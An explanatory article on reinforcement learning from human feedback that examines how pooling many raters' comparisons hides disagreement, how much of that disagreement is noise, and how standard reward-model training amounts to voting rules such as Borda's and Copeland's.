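# Training AI on feedback from several raters and from groups, beyond pairwise comparisons

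## Training a model on human comparisons, and what a group adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Usually, a developer shows someone two responses to the same request and asks which is better. The developer collects thousands of these choices from many people and uses them to make the model more likely to write the kind of response people prefer. The method suits requests for which nobody can write down what makes an answer good, such as for an engaging story, because most people can still tell which of two attempts they like more.

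A person who judges responses in this way is a rater, also called an annotator or labeller in research papers. Standard practice pools raters' answers as if one person had given them all. But a tally of their choices can hide how widely raters differ, whether they split into camps, and which responses nearly all of them could accept. Researchers have tried to keep this information by recording who gave which answer, asking more detailed questions, modelling raters separately, and having groups judge together.

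RLHF comes after pre-training, which teaches a model to predict the next word of a text. A pre-trained model therefore continues a prompt instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025; latest version September 2026) prompts one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about governors, gambling law and plant breeding. A model with further training answers in two sentences. Lambert divides this further training into three kinds: instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Human comparisons matter most where no such check exists. Some developers now have a language model make the comparisons, which costs much less (Coyne,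 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). In one variant, constitutional AI, people still choose the principles that the judging model applies.

### From a choice on a screen to a trained model

In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia, each rater reads a conversation that ends in a request, followed by responses from two different language models (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The rater picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marks that neither response is valid. The rater also justifies the choice in one or two sentences. Raters may search the web to check facts but may not consult a language model.

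Other projects ask raters for less detail, or show them more responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a procedure that became the template for later work. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Whatever format raters use, the training data usually end up as pairwise comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

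A win does not say how good either response is. To get from wins to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response y to a given prompt has a score r(y), and that the chance of preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

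The logistic function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities. The comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. A high score means that a response tends to beat the alternatives, which may all be poor.

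The scores come from a reward model. This is typically a language model whose final, word-predicting layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, so that it can score responses no rater ever saw. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

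If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores nearly three times as strongly. To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learnt from and 69.6% of the choices of raters left out. Raters from the training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

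The last stage trains the language model itself. At this stage it goes by the name of the policy, written π, and amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely in small steps. Left to run freely, this process tends to find text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what raters judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref:

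maximise the average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions lie apart and equals zero when they coincide. The number β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Training thus multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β at 0.1, a gap of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters disagree, an error in combining their views that barely changes the scores can greatly change what the model writes.

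*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which works backwards from that solution to the scores. The best policy determines the scores up to a constant for each prompt, so β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) can replace r(y) in the logistic loss. The developer then trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as a classification problem, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it leaves out the same information about raters.

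The procedure works well when judged by raters' preferences, which it trains the model to satisfy. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its untuned predecessor of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when the InstructGPT model had only one hundredth as many parameters.

### What the stored data keep

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater. As Liu and colleagues observe, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, so it treats two raters' different choices as noisy measurements of the same quantity. Developers mostly collect data that cannot show whether this assumption is wrong. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT but, because of cost, had most comparisons judged by only one person each. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), the major public datasets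 also have either one rater per item or one consensus label.

When several raters judge the same item, a developer can train on all their answers or first reduce them to a majority vote. Suppose seven raters out of ten prefer response A to response B. If all ten answers go into training, the loss is smallest when the model predicts a 70% chance of preferring A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 points between the two scores. If a majority vote comes first, the model is trained on the single label "A", just as if all ten raters had preferred A, and the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. Pooling the answers therefore preserves the win rate, the share of raters who prefer one response to the other on a given prompt, while a majority vote preserves only whether that share was above or below half. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take the majority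 vote first, and either choice commits the developer to a voting rule.

Some datasets remove disagreement on purpose. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gathered three to five answers per item on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. If four raters answer −2, 1, 2 and 2, this method drops the −2 and records a clear win for the second response. The researchers discarded items whose three closest answers were still too far apart, such as −2, −2 and 2, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. Answers of −1, 1 and 1 become a tie after averaging and rounding. The published data include ties, but reward-model training omits them. Agreement among raters in the finished dataset is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering.

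Datasets often omit rater identities as well. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which to compare expert raters with ordinary crowdworkers and found few suitable ones. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of Nvidia's dataset, did not include rater identities. PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and many different models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref was suitable because it has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four raters, two of them experts. Yet when *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to train reward models, it picked one of the four raters' judgments at random for each comparison, to imitate how developers typically collect data.

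Pooled data, in which nobody can tell which answers came from the same person, are still the norm. Linked data let a researcher trace several answers to one rater, who may stay anonymous, but the links are of little use if each rater answers only once or twice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 raters in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each.

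Whether any of this counts as a loss depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle. They did this for InstructGPT, where OpenAI screened applicants partly by their agreement with its own researchers, who also settled edge cases in a shared chat room. In this role, a dissenting answer is a mistake, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct it. Raters may instead supply evidence. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, crowdworkers interpreted those two words as they saw fit, and the company did not filter them by agreement. If the evidence concerns what a community thinks, the disagreement is itself the finding, and it is lost when the answers are reduced to a single label. Finally, raters may represent the public and have some authority over the model's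 behaviour, which makes how their votes are counted a question of fairness.

Instructions should match the role raters are meant to play, but often they don't say what that role is. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but weren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Projects of this kind often supply a rubric, but Community Alignment told its raters to follow their own opinion. The comparisons alone don't show whether raters disagreed about how to apply a rubric or had different opinions.

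### What a group can add

"Group feedback" can mean that several people judge the same item separately, as in MultiPref, whether or not anyone later combines their answers. It can also mean a joint judgement that several people reach together, usually after discussion. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 2024 AI mediator that turned a small group's written views on a divisive political issue into a shared statement. Such a statement need not match any member's original view, so counting the members' separate opinions would not have produced it. The phrase also has an unrelated use, for groups of behaviours rather than people. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one person compares two groups of simulated robot movements.

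Separate and joint judgements are worth the extra effort only if they supply information that win rates lack. A group-level signal is a fact about a set of raters that their win rates do not show. Suppose a hundred people compare a frank reply and a gentle reply to someone whose marriage is in trouble, and they split 50–50. All hundred may have found the replies equally good and picked at random. Or fifty may firmly want the frank reply and fifty the gentle one, and all of them would choose the same way tomorrow. The win rate is the same in both cases, so the existence of two camps is a group-level signal.

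Standard training treats indifferent raters and two equal camps with opposite preferences alike. In both cases, the logistic loss is smallest when the two replies have equal scores, and equal scores leave the odds between the replies as they were in the starting model. This does no harm if the raters are indifferent. If one camp prefers frank replies and the other gentle ones, the model keeps giving each kind in proportions that no rater chose, and whichever reply a user gets, there is an even chance that they prefer the other. A developer who knew of the camps could ask users which manner they want, or look for a third reply that both camps accept.

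A rater's recorded choice may hide indifference, partly because many interfaces force a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses inconsistency in raters' answers to test whether those answers express a preference at all. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish three cases, and they propose a different remedy for each. If raters share one view but answer erratically, the developer can average out the noise. If they hold lasting and opposed views, the model should adapt to the user. If they would have declined to choose had the interface allowed it, the developer should ask further questions or train the model to abstain.

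## How often raters disagree, and how much of it is noise

The choice among these remedies depends on how often raters disagree and why, and measuring either requires more than one answer per item. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets in which several people judged every pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Nvidia first published only combined scores for HelpSteer2 and left out the most disputed items. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual answers, including those for the disputed items.

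MultiPref's raters marked one response as significantly or slightly better than the other, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They classed a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were divided. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, raters had significant preferences for opposite responses. The stricter definition reverses which dataset looks more contentious, and none of these figures is a general rate of disagreement.

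Occasional mistakes could also produce this much disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees which of two responses is better, but each rater independently picks the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time. Four raters will then disagree on 34% of pairs. Significant preferences on both sides are less likely to be mistakes, but we can't tell why raters disagreed from the number of divided pairs alone.

### Why raters divided

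Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair, to see whether they agreed. Length came up most often, in 38% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53 when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Formatting, such as lists and headings, came up in 20% and 32% respectively, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%.

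About a fifth of divided pairs in each dataset had a prompt with more than one sensible reading. For example, when two models were told to pretend to be a database server, one described the server's qualities, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Errors that some raters may have missed or minded less contributed to the disagreement in 14% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref also includes harmful requests, and raters often disagreed about which of two refusals to them was better.

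Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite this result in arguing that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, though they concede that telling it apart from error is still hard in practice. The list of causes doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers assigned the causes by reading the divided pairs and agreed with each other only moderately (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For example, a rater who doesn't care about length and picks at random between a long answer and a short one can leave the same record as a rater who dislikes long answers.

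Disagreement is not all random if it depends on who the raters are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. On average, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%.

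Traits explain only a small share of the variation, partly because the researchers chose requests that range from harmless to plainly harmful, so most of the variation is between requests. These traits also don't capture every firm difference of opinion, since people of the same age, education and politics can hold opposite views. The result therefore shows that some of the disagreement is systematic, but not how much.

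### Whether reward models can detect a divided pair

A reward model that reflected disagreement would give nearly equal scores to two responses that split raters evenly, and clearly different scores to two on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and using either majority votes or every rater's answer. They then used 500 new pairs from each dataset to test whether a small gap between scores indicated a divided pair. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

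On MultiPref, the result was 0.46 for the model trained on majority votes and 0.44 for the model trained on all answers. On HelpSteer2, the results were 0.48 and 0.49. For two much larger published reward models, the results on MultiPref were 0.49 and 0.40. The score gaps therefore did not predict disagreement, and if anything they were slightly wider where raters disagreed.

The poor result is more surprising for the models trained on all answers, because those answers preserve the win rate. But for a new pair, a reward model has to infer from the text how raters would split. Length and formatting may be part of the problem. If they strongly influence the scores and also divide raters, the widest score gaps will often fall on pairs that raters disagree about.

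The text gives some indication of when raters will disagree. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both an average score and a spread for each response, the measure rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. These models predicted individual choices as accurately as ordinary reward models.

Language models that act as judges in benchmarks have the same weakness. With one widely used judging prompt, a model declared a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and on 74% of those where they were divided. Such judges can penalise a developer for a deliberate policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, that one of their reward models rated as most divisive. In 21 of them, the models' answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time.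 On six ambiguous prompts, one of the models asked the user what they meant, and the judge preferred the other answer on five of them.

### When the responses on offer are too alike

How much disagreement a dataset contains also depends on which responses raters compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 25 people on each item, using requests with no single right answer, and found wide disagreement on many items. But models often answer such requests similarly. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the responses compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver.

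Similar responses can add noise to the data and hide real differences between raters. If both responses use a river metaphor, a rater has little basis for choosing between them and may pick more or less at random. A rater who wanted something else entirely has no way to say so.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measures how much is lost in the second way. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Every participant saw 20 everyday requests, each with a model's ordinary answer and three responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. For some requests, one of the three was traditional or religious, one secular and one balanced. For others, the contrast was between personal autonomy and economic or physical security. In all five countries,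 people's choices varied widely on both dimensions.

The researchers then gave 21 language models the same requests. In English, the models' answers leaned almost exclusively towards secular values and personal autonomy, which covered only 41% of participants' preferences. When a model wrote four responses to a request, an average of only 15% of these sets included a traditional response, and 30% included one that stressed security. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values.

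Changing the prompt helped. The researchers asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", so that having one kind of response in the set made a second of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. With the new prompt, 60% of sets included a traditional response and 53% included one that stressed security.

To test how this affects training, the researchers used PRISM, whose responses came from 21 models. A model acting as judge picked the response that best fitted a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained other models on these choices. Training on PRISM's original responses had little effect. The judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time. With negatively correlated responses to the same prompts, that share rose to 70–90%. The judge applied one value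 at a time, so conflict among raters cannot explain the small effect with the original responses. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn from raters who want different things.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* applies the same sampling method in its Community Alignment dataset. Raters chose among four responses. At the start of each conversation, a model had written three of the four together so that they would be diverse. Raters wrote many of the prompts themselves, but the researchers also gave the same prompts to many people, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. Ten raters per prompt show how a group splits much better than MultiPref's four per pair. Because the researchers deliberately made the responses differ, the dataset is better evidence of what people can disagree about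 than of how often they disagree over models' usual output.

PRISM is smaller, with 1,500 participants and a median of 19 comparisons each, compared with 67 in Community Alignment. Each item has only one rater, but some participants scored an identical exchange more than once, so PRISM is useful for studying how raters disagree with their own earlier answers.

### The case that many answers are noise

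One PRISM participant saw the same friendly greeting three times in response to the prompt "Hello" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, collected 44 cases in which a participant gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They argue that developers should ask whether raters' answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

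The argument draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with their own earlier answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one, using whatever comes to mind. For example, their choices change when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. Raters may also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive.

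Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, including all those about greetings and thanks. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One such rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first looked balanced and then evasive. Four cases suggested that the rater had misread the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers selected cases in which the scores differed, so these proportions don't show how common inconsistency is. PRISM's scale also makes inconsistency easier to find. A participant's scores can change from one day to the next while the same response stays on top, and training on comparisons uses only the order.

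Ghafouri and colleagues state that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. This figure may not show how many verdicts depend on people who contradict themselves, because raters saw each request only once and the researchers had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and counted raters with a high ratio as inconsistent.

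This measure can make careful raters look inconsistent. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to cover the whole range from harmless to harmful. A rater who gives 10 to an innocent question about self-harm and 90 to a request for instructions has not contradicted themselves, but their ratings within the theme vary widely. They would look perfectly consistent if they gave 90 to anything that mentions self-harm.

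The 18.6% figure also needs correcting, because it appears to add two separate results. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore reverses about 11% of labels. Dropping any half of the raters would probably reverse some, especially since PluriHarms aimed for almost two-thirds of its requests to be of middling harmfulness. These results show that the choice of raters can decide a borderline label, but they are weak evidence that the raters' answers were noise.

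A smaller test in the same paper measures noise more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in PluriHarms that were essentially the same but worded differently. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. There were only three pairs, and the researchers themselves decided which requests were equivalent. Still, the results look more like a mostly steady group with a substantial minority of erratic answers than like general randomness.

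In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were switched. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

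Participants who didn't notice a swap may still have had a preference. They no longer had the two responses side by side, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported anything odd. The experiment casts more doubt on written explanations, such as those in Community Alignment and HelpSteer3-Preference, than on the choices themselves.

A developer whose usual checks measure only accuracy could also miss the damage from this kind of noise. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, the accuracy of a small reward model fell by less than one percentage point. Reversing 16% halved the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. For a larger model, halving the gap took 33%.

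### Asking the same people again

A single round of answers can't distinguish raters who have lasting tastes from raters who have no real preference. If asked again a week later, raters with lasting tastes should mostly choose the same way, while those with no real preference should often switch. Saravanan and colleagues prove that how much more people disagree with each other than with their own earlier answers is a measure of persistent disagreement.

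Few researchers have asked raters twice about the same model responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own chat history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68%. The other 32% were not all reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". They preferred the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

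For comparison, InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, and OpenAI had screened its raters partly for agreement, so they don't show that people agree with strangers more than with themselves. But people's inconsistency over time can evidently be as large as the disagreement that researchers usually attribute to differences between people.

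A larger study used moral choices instead of chatbot responses. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were steadiest when nearly everything favoured one patient. Someone who departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give different answers 32% of the time. The hardest kidney choices were therefore about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons. Two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, so those who remained may have been unusually conscientious.

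Raters can change their answers for reasons other than noise. Some participants in the kidney study seemed to settle on a simpler rule over the sessions, while others changed with no visible pattern. Keswani and colleagues point out that a person may reach a better judgement after reflection, or may just be tired, and that researchers often cannot tell which from the choices alone. Consistent disagreement also does not prove that raters have different values. Two raters who always understand "helpful" differently will disagree every time, and clearer instructions might be enough to resolve this.

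No one yet knows what share of the disagreement in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 would remain if the same raters judged the same items again. In the chatbot study, each participant judged answers to their own questions, so their judgements can't be compared with other people's on the same items. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, raters in widely used datasets rarely judge the same response twice. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two judgements. In their example, a project that pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 judgements would spend another $250 on 500 repeats.

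## How pooled comparisons produce a single ranking

Even if every rater has clear and stable preferences, a developer who trains one model on all of their comparisons has to combine conflicting choices into a single score for each response. Any procedure for this is in effect a voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has examined such rules since the eighteenth century. Once we know which rule standard training applies, we can find many of its faults in that literature.

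Suppose raters judge three responses to one prompt. 60% of them rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each rater always chooses according to their ranking, which gives these win rates:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives B the highest score.

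### Why the fit follows the average win rate

The last column of the table is the Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the other candidates. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the eighteenth century. When every rater ranks all the candidates, the score amounts to awarding points by place, with zero for last, one for second to last, and so on.

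A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided that three conditions hold: each response can take any score, the developer knows the true win rate for every pair, and all pairs count equally. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write P(y, z) for the win rate of y against z. For this pair, the expected logistic loss is

−P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

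If r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all of y's rivals, so

sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of P(y, z).

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of rivals gives the Borda score, which is the response's average win rate. The fit therefore matches each response's average win rate exactly, although it may get every individual pair wrong.

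To see why the order of the scores must match, we can add ½ to both sides, as if y also met itself and won half the time. The left-hand side becomes the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the candidates, with t set to r(y). This sum is the same function of t for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the key equation appears in a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

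In the example, the fitted scores put B 0.31 points above A and A 1.24 points above C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It offsets this overestimate by predicting that only 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. If the developer then trains a policy with the drift penalty β set to 0.1, the odds of B against A become about 21 times those in the starting model. Direct preference optimisation gives the same result under the same conditions.

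If we remove C, the fit reproduces A's 60% win rate against B and puts A 0.41 points ahead, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B. C matters only because B beats it more often than A does, which raises B's average. Responses that appear more often also count more in the average. B therefore comes first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the responses that raters see, and that share depends on how often a model writes C.

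B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Borda's rule tends to select responses that most people find acceptable, and many would call that a sensible compromise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls the outcome counterintuitive in a similar example, where three of five people like blue best but Borda's rule picks red. Halpern and colleagues also report the usual complaint that the rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

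Rankings alone can't determine which response is better on average, because they don't show how strongly raters prefer one to another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and let a response's utility for a rater be how good it is for them, from 0 to 1. If the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% value B at 1 and A at 0, the average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. If the 60% instead value B at only 0.1, and the 40% value A at 0.8, the averages are 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B. Both populations would produce the same table of win rates.

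### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which changes the voting rule. Every win rate in the table becomes 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this share is Copeland's rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

Response A is a Condorcet winner, meaning a majority of raters prefers it to each of the other responses. Copeland's rule always ranks such a response first, and removing one of the losing responses can't change that. But the rule ignores the size of each majority, so a lead of 51% to 49% counts as much as unanimity. A still ranks first even though 40% of raters like it least.

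Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that standard training often respects majorities without any such vote, and that this helps to explain why it works well. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of responses. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so Borda's rule and Copeland's rule give the same ranking. If the recorded comparisons contain a Condorcet winner, training gives it the highest score. The assumption is realistic in one respect, since OpenAI had most comparisons for InstructGPT judged by only one person each.

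However, when only one rater judges a pair, that rater's choice counts as the majority, and it is weak evidence of what most of the population prefers. Suppose a different rater, picked at random, judges each of the three pairs in the example. B always beats C. There is a 36% chance that A wins both of its comparisons and comes first, and a 40% chance that the rater who compares A and B prefers B, which then comes first. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. Xiao and colleagues' theorem holds in every case, but A comes first in only 36% of the datasets, even though most of the population prefers it to both B and C. If one rater ranks all the responses, as for InstructGPT, A comes first 60% of the time.

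The result also applies to one prompt at a time, whereas a reward model learns from many at once. If thousands of prompts each come with frank, gentle and evasive answers, the reward model can learn how the three types compare in general. Even if each prompt has only one rater, many raters will have compared frank answers with gentle ones. The win rates between types are then fractions again, and the model will rank the types by something close to Borda's rule.

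Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring a second rater. They recommend that developers who do collect several answers per pair train on the majority vote. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a narrow majority should prevail over a broadly acceptable alternative.

### Near-duplicate responses

Because a Borda score is an average over the candidates, it changes when one of them appears in several versions. In the example, B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6. If three paraphrases of A are added, and raters choose at random between any two versions of A, A's score falls to 0.54. B's falls further, to 0.52, because B is now compared with four versions of the one response that beats it. A now ranks first, although the paraphrases added no information about the raters.

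Language models often produce such near-duplicates, like the many river metaphors for time. A developer can delete exact copies, but it is harder to decide whether two differently worded answers are the same.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard training is not robust to approximate clones. A method has this property if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the existing scores, and the two similar responses get nearly the same score. In one example, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions that featured romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions that featured art came first.

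The proposed remedy gives each response a weight that reflects how much of the space of possible responses it represents. The developer first uses a language model's numerical representation of text to convert responses into points. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in the logistic loss in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

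Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weighting with candidates at three corners of a square. The candidate between the other two has a weight of 25%, and the others have 37.5% each. When a near-duplicate is added next to one of the outer candidates, the weight at that corner rises from 37.5% to 42%, and the other two candidates have 34% and 24%. Without weighting, that corner's share would have risen from a third to a half. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave roughly the same average scores with and without the near-duplicates.

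The weights depend on the representation, which may place two answers close together when raters would not. For example, a refusal and a partial answer can share most of their words. The developer also has to define the whole space of responses. Procaccia and colleagues designed the Paris data to show the problem clearly, and they note that the data don't show how often near-duplicates distort real reward models.

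### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

Borda's rule at least respects unanimity. If every rater ranks one response above another, the first has the higher average win rate and so the higher score. But this holds only if each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so adjusting one score affects others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of numbers describing each response, and training adjusts only the weights. The paper proves that fitting the weights with the logistic loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can reverse a preference that all raters share. Taking a majority vote first doesn't prevent this, because any rule that produces a linear reward from majority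 preferences alone can make the same mistake.

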